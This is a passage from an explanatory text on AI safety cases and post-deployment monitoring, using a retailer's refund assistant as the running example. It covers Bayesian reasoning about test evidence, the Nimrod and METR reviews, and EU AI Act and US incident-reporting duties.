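For the refund assistant, the claim might be that it is safe enough to decide English-language refund requests from US customers under the current policy. The argument is that it could endanger people mainly by failing to pass on a report of an injury or a dangerous product, or by giving dangerous advice.

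| Step in the argument | Evidence | Reopen the case if |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant recognises such reports | Reviewers' own search of about 650 reports a quarter | The model, its instructions or the range of products changes |
| Its alerts reach a trained person within an hour | Live reports since the repair, including night shifts | The alert program or the rota changes, or an alert fails |
| Its replies don't encourage anyone to keep using a dangerous product | Staged cases and a reading of real replies | Anyone finds such a reply |
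| No other serious danger is likely | Complaints, the incident log and a search by someone outside the team | A dangerous event fits none of the steps above |

The case should also lapse when any of its evidence expires, even if nothing seems to have changed.

Errors in separate steps add up. If the retailer showed that the assistant misses at most 1 per cent of reports and that at most 1 per cent of alerts fail, up to 2 per cent of reports might still reach nobody, so the 99 per cent claim could be false. To show that each step fails at most 0.5 per cent of the time, the retailer would need about 600 reports without a failure, which would take twelve weeks. Checking whether each report reached a trained person covers both steps and takes 300 reports. After the heater incident, the retailer can't complete this case for at least six weeks, so staff should keep reading every request that might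 mention an injury.

### How a safety case can mislead

People who write a safety case usually want the system to stay in use, and tend to look for evidence that supports this. Passing many easy tests can be weaker evidence of safety than passing one test that an unsafe system would probably fail. Suppose an assistant has a 95 per cent chance of passing a test if it is safe and an 80 per cent chance if it isn't. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that it is safe should be 54 per cent confident after one pass, and 85 per cent confident after it passes ten independent tests of this kind. If an unsafe assistant had only a 10 per cent chance of passing, a single pass would raise their confidence from 50 to 90 per cent.

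The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

An outside reader can catch such errors in an AI company's argument. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of later evidence, including its own tests.

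Stale evidence is harder to notice because every document in the file may once have been accurate. The retailer's alerts failed at night for 17 days before anyone knew, and a safety case citing the previous month's successful alerts would have looked convincing throughout. Writing the conditions for reopening next to each piece of evidence helps only if the person who changes the rota knows the safety case depends on it.

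### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's main requirements apply to high-risk systems. Under the 2026 amendments, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. For most of the listed uses, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) assesses whether its own system meets the requirements.

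Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life. The provider must include the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. Buyers can then check this claim against their own cases. But the article sets no minimum accuracy, and a figure from before release does not show how the system performs later.

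Article 72 comes closest to what earlier sections recommend. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. This could produce evidence about all four properties, or little more than a plan and a few charts, because the article doesn't prescribe random samples, reference labels or limits that would trigger action. Much of the necessary data will belong to the organisations that use the system.

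Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authority, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. For medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights fall under this article, since device law already covers injuries. The reports will be useful evidence of how systems endanger people, but estimating how often this happens also requires figures on how much the systems are used.

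One duty already applies. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

### What US law requires

NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report the most serious crashes within five days. The reports provide evidence about safety, although they don't include the miles driven. NHTSA can penalize companies that leave out information. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its reports left out that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian after hitting her.

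Makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, or about a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. This rule works for a broken pump, but when a program fails to flag a tumour, there is no obvious malfunction, and the doctor may never connect the late diagnosis with the software. The FDA can also order a maker to study a device after release, under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Such a study could provide good evidence of validity and safety, but the FDA has to order each one and can do so only for certain kinds of device.

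This helps explain the low figure for surveillance plans that Dolin and colleagues cite, which probably comes from a 2024 paper by Muralidharan and colleagues. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* examined public FDA documents for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found that 9.0 per cent of the documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. Some of the other makers may well monitor their devices without disclosing it in these documents, but a hospital choosing a product can't tell which ones do.

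| Duty | Evidence it can provide | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 15 | Validity and security at release | No minimum level |
| EU Article 72 | All four properties, if the plan is good | The provider designs the plan and holds the results |
| EU Article 73 | Safety | No figures on use |
| US crash reports | Safety | No mileage |
| US device reports | Safety, and some failures of reliability | Missed diagnoses are hard to recognise |
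| US section 522 studies | Validity and safety | Only when the FDA orders one |

The refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk in the EU, and it is neither a car nor a medical device. US product-safety law requires a retailer to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. That duty applies to the heater, not the assistant, but a failed alert could easily cause the retailer to miss the deadline.

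Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US public law on performance measurement, evidence-based policy and procurement already supports continuous evaluation. A government agency that buys an AI system could therefore require monthly error rates in the contract without a new statute. In *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to combine data on how people use AI with data on incidents and their effects. This would supply the usage figures that incident reports lack.
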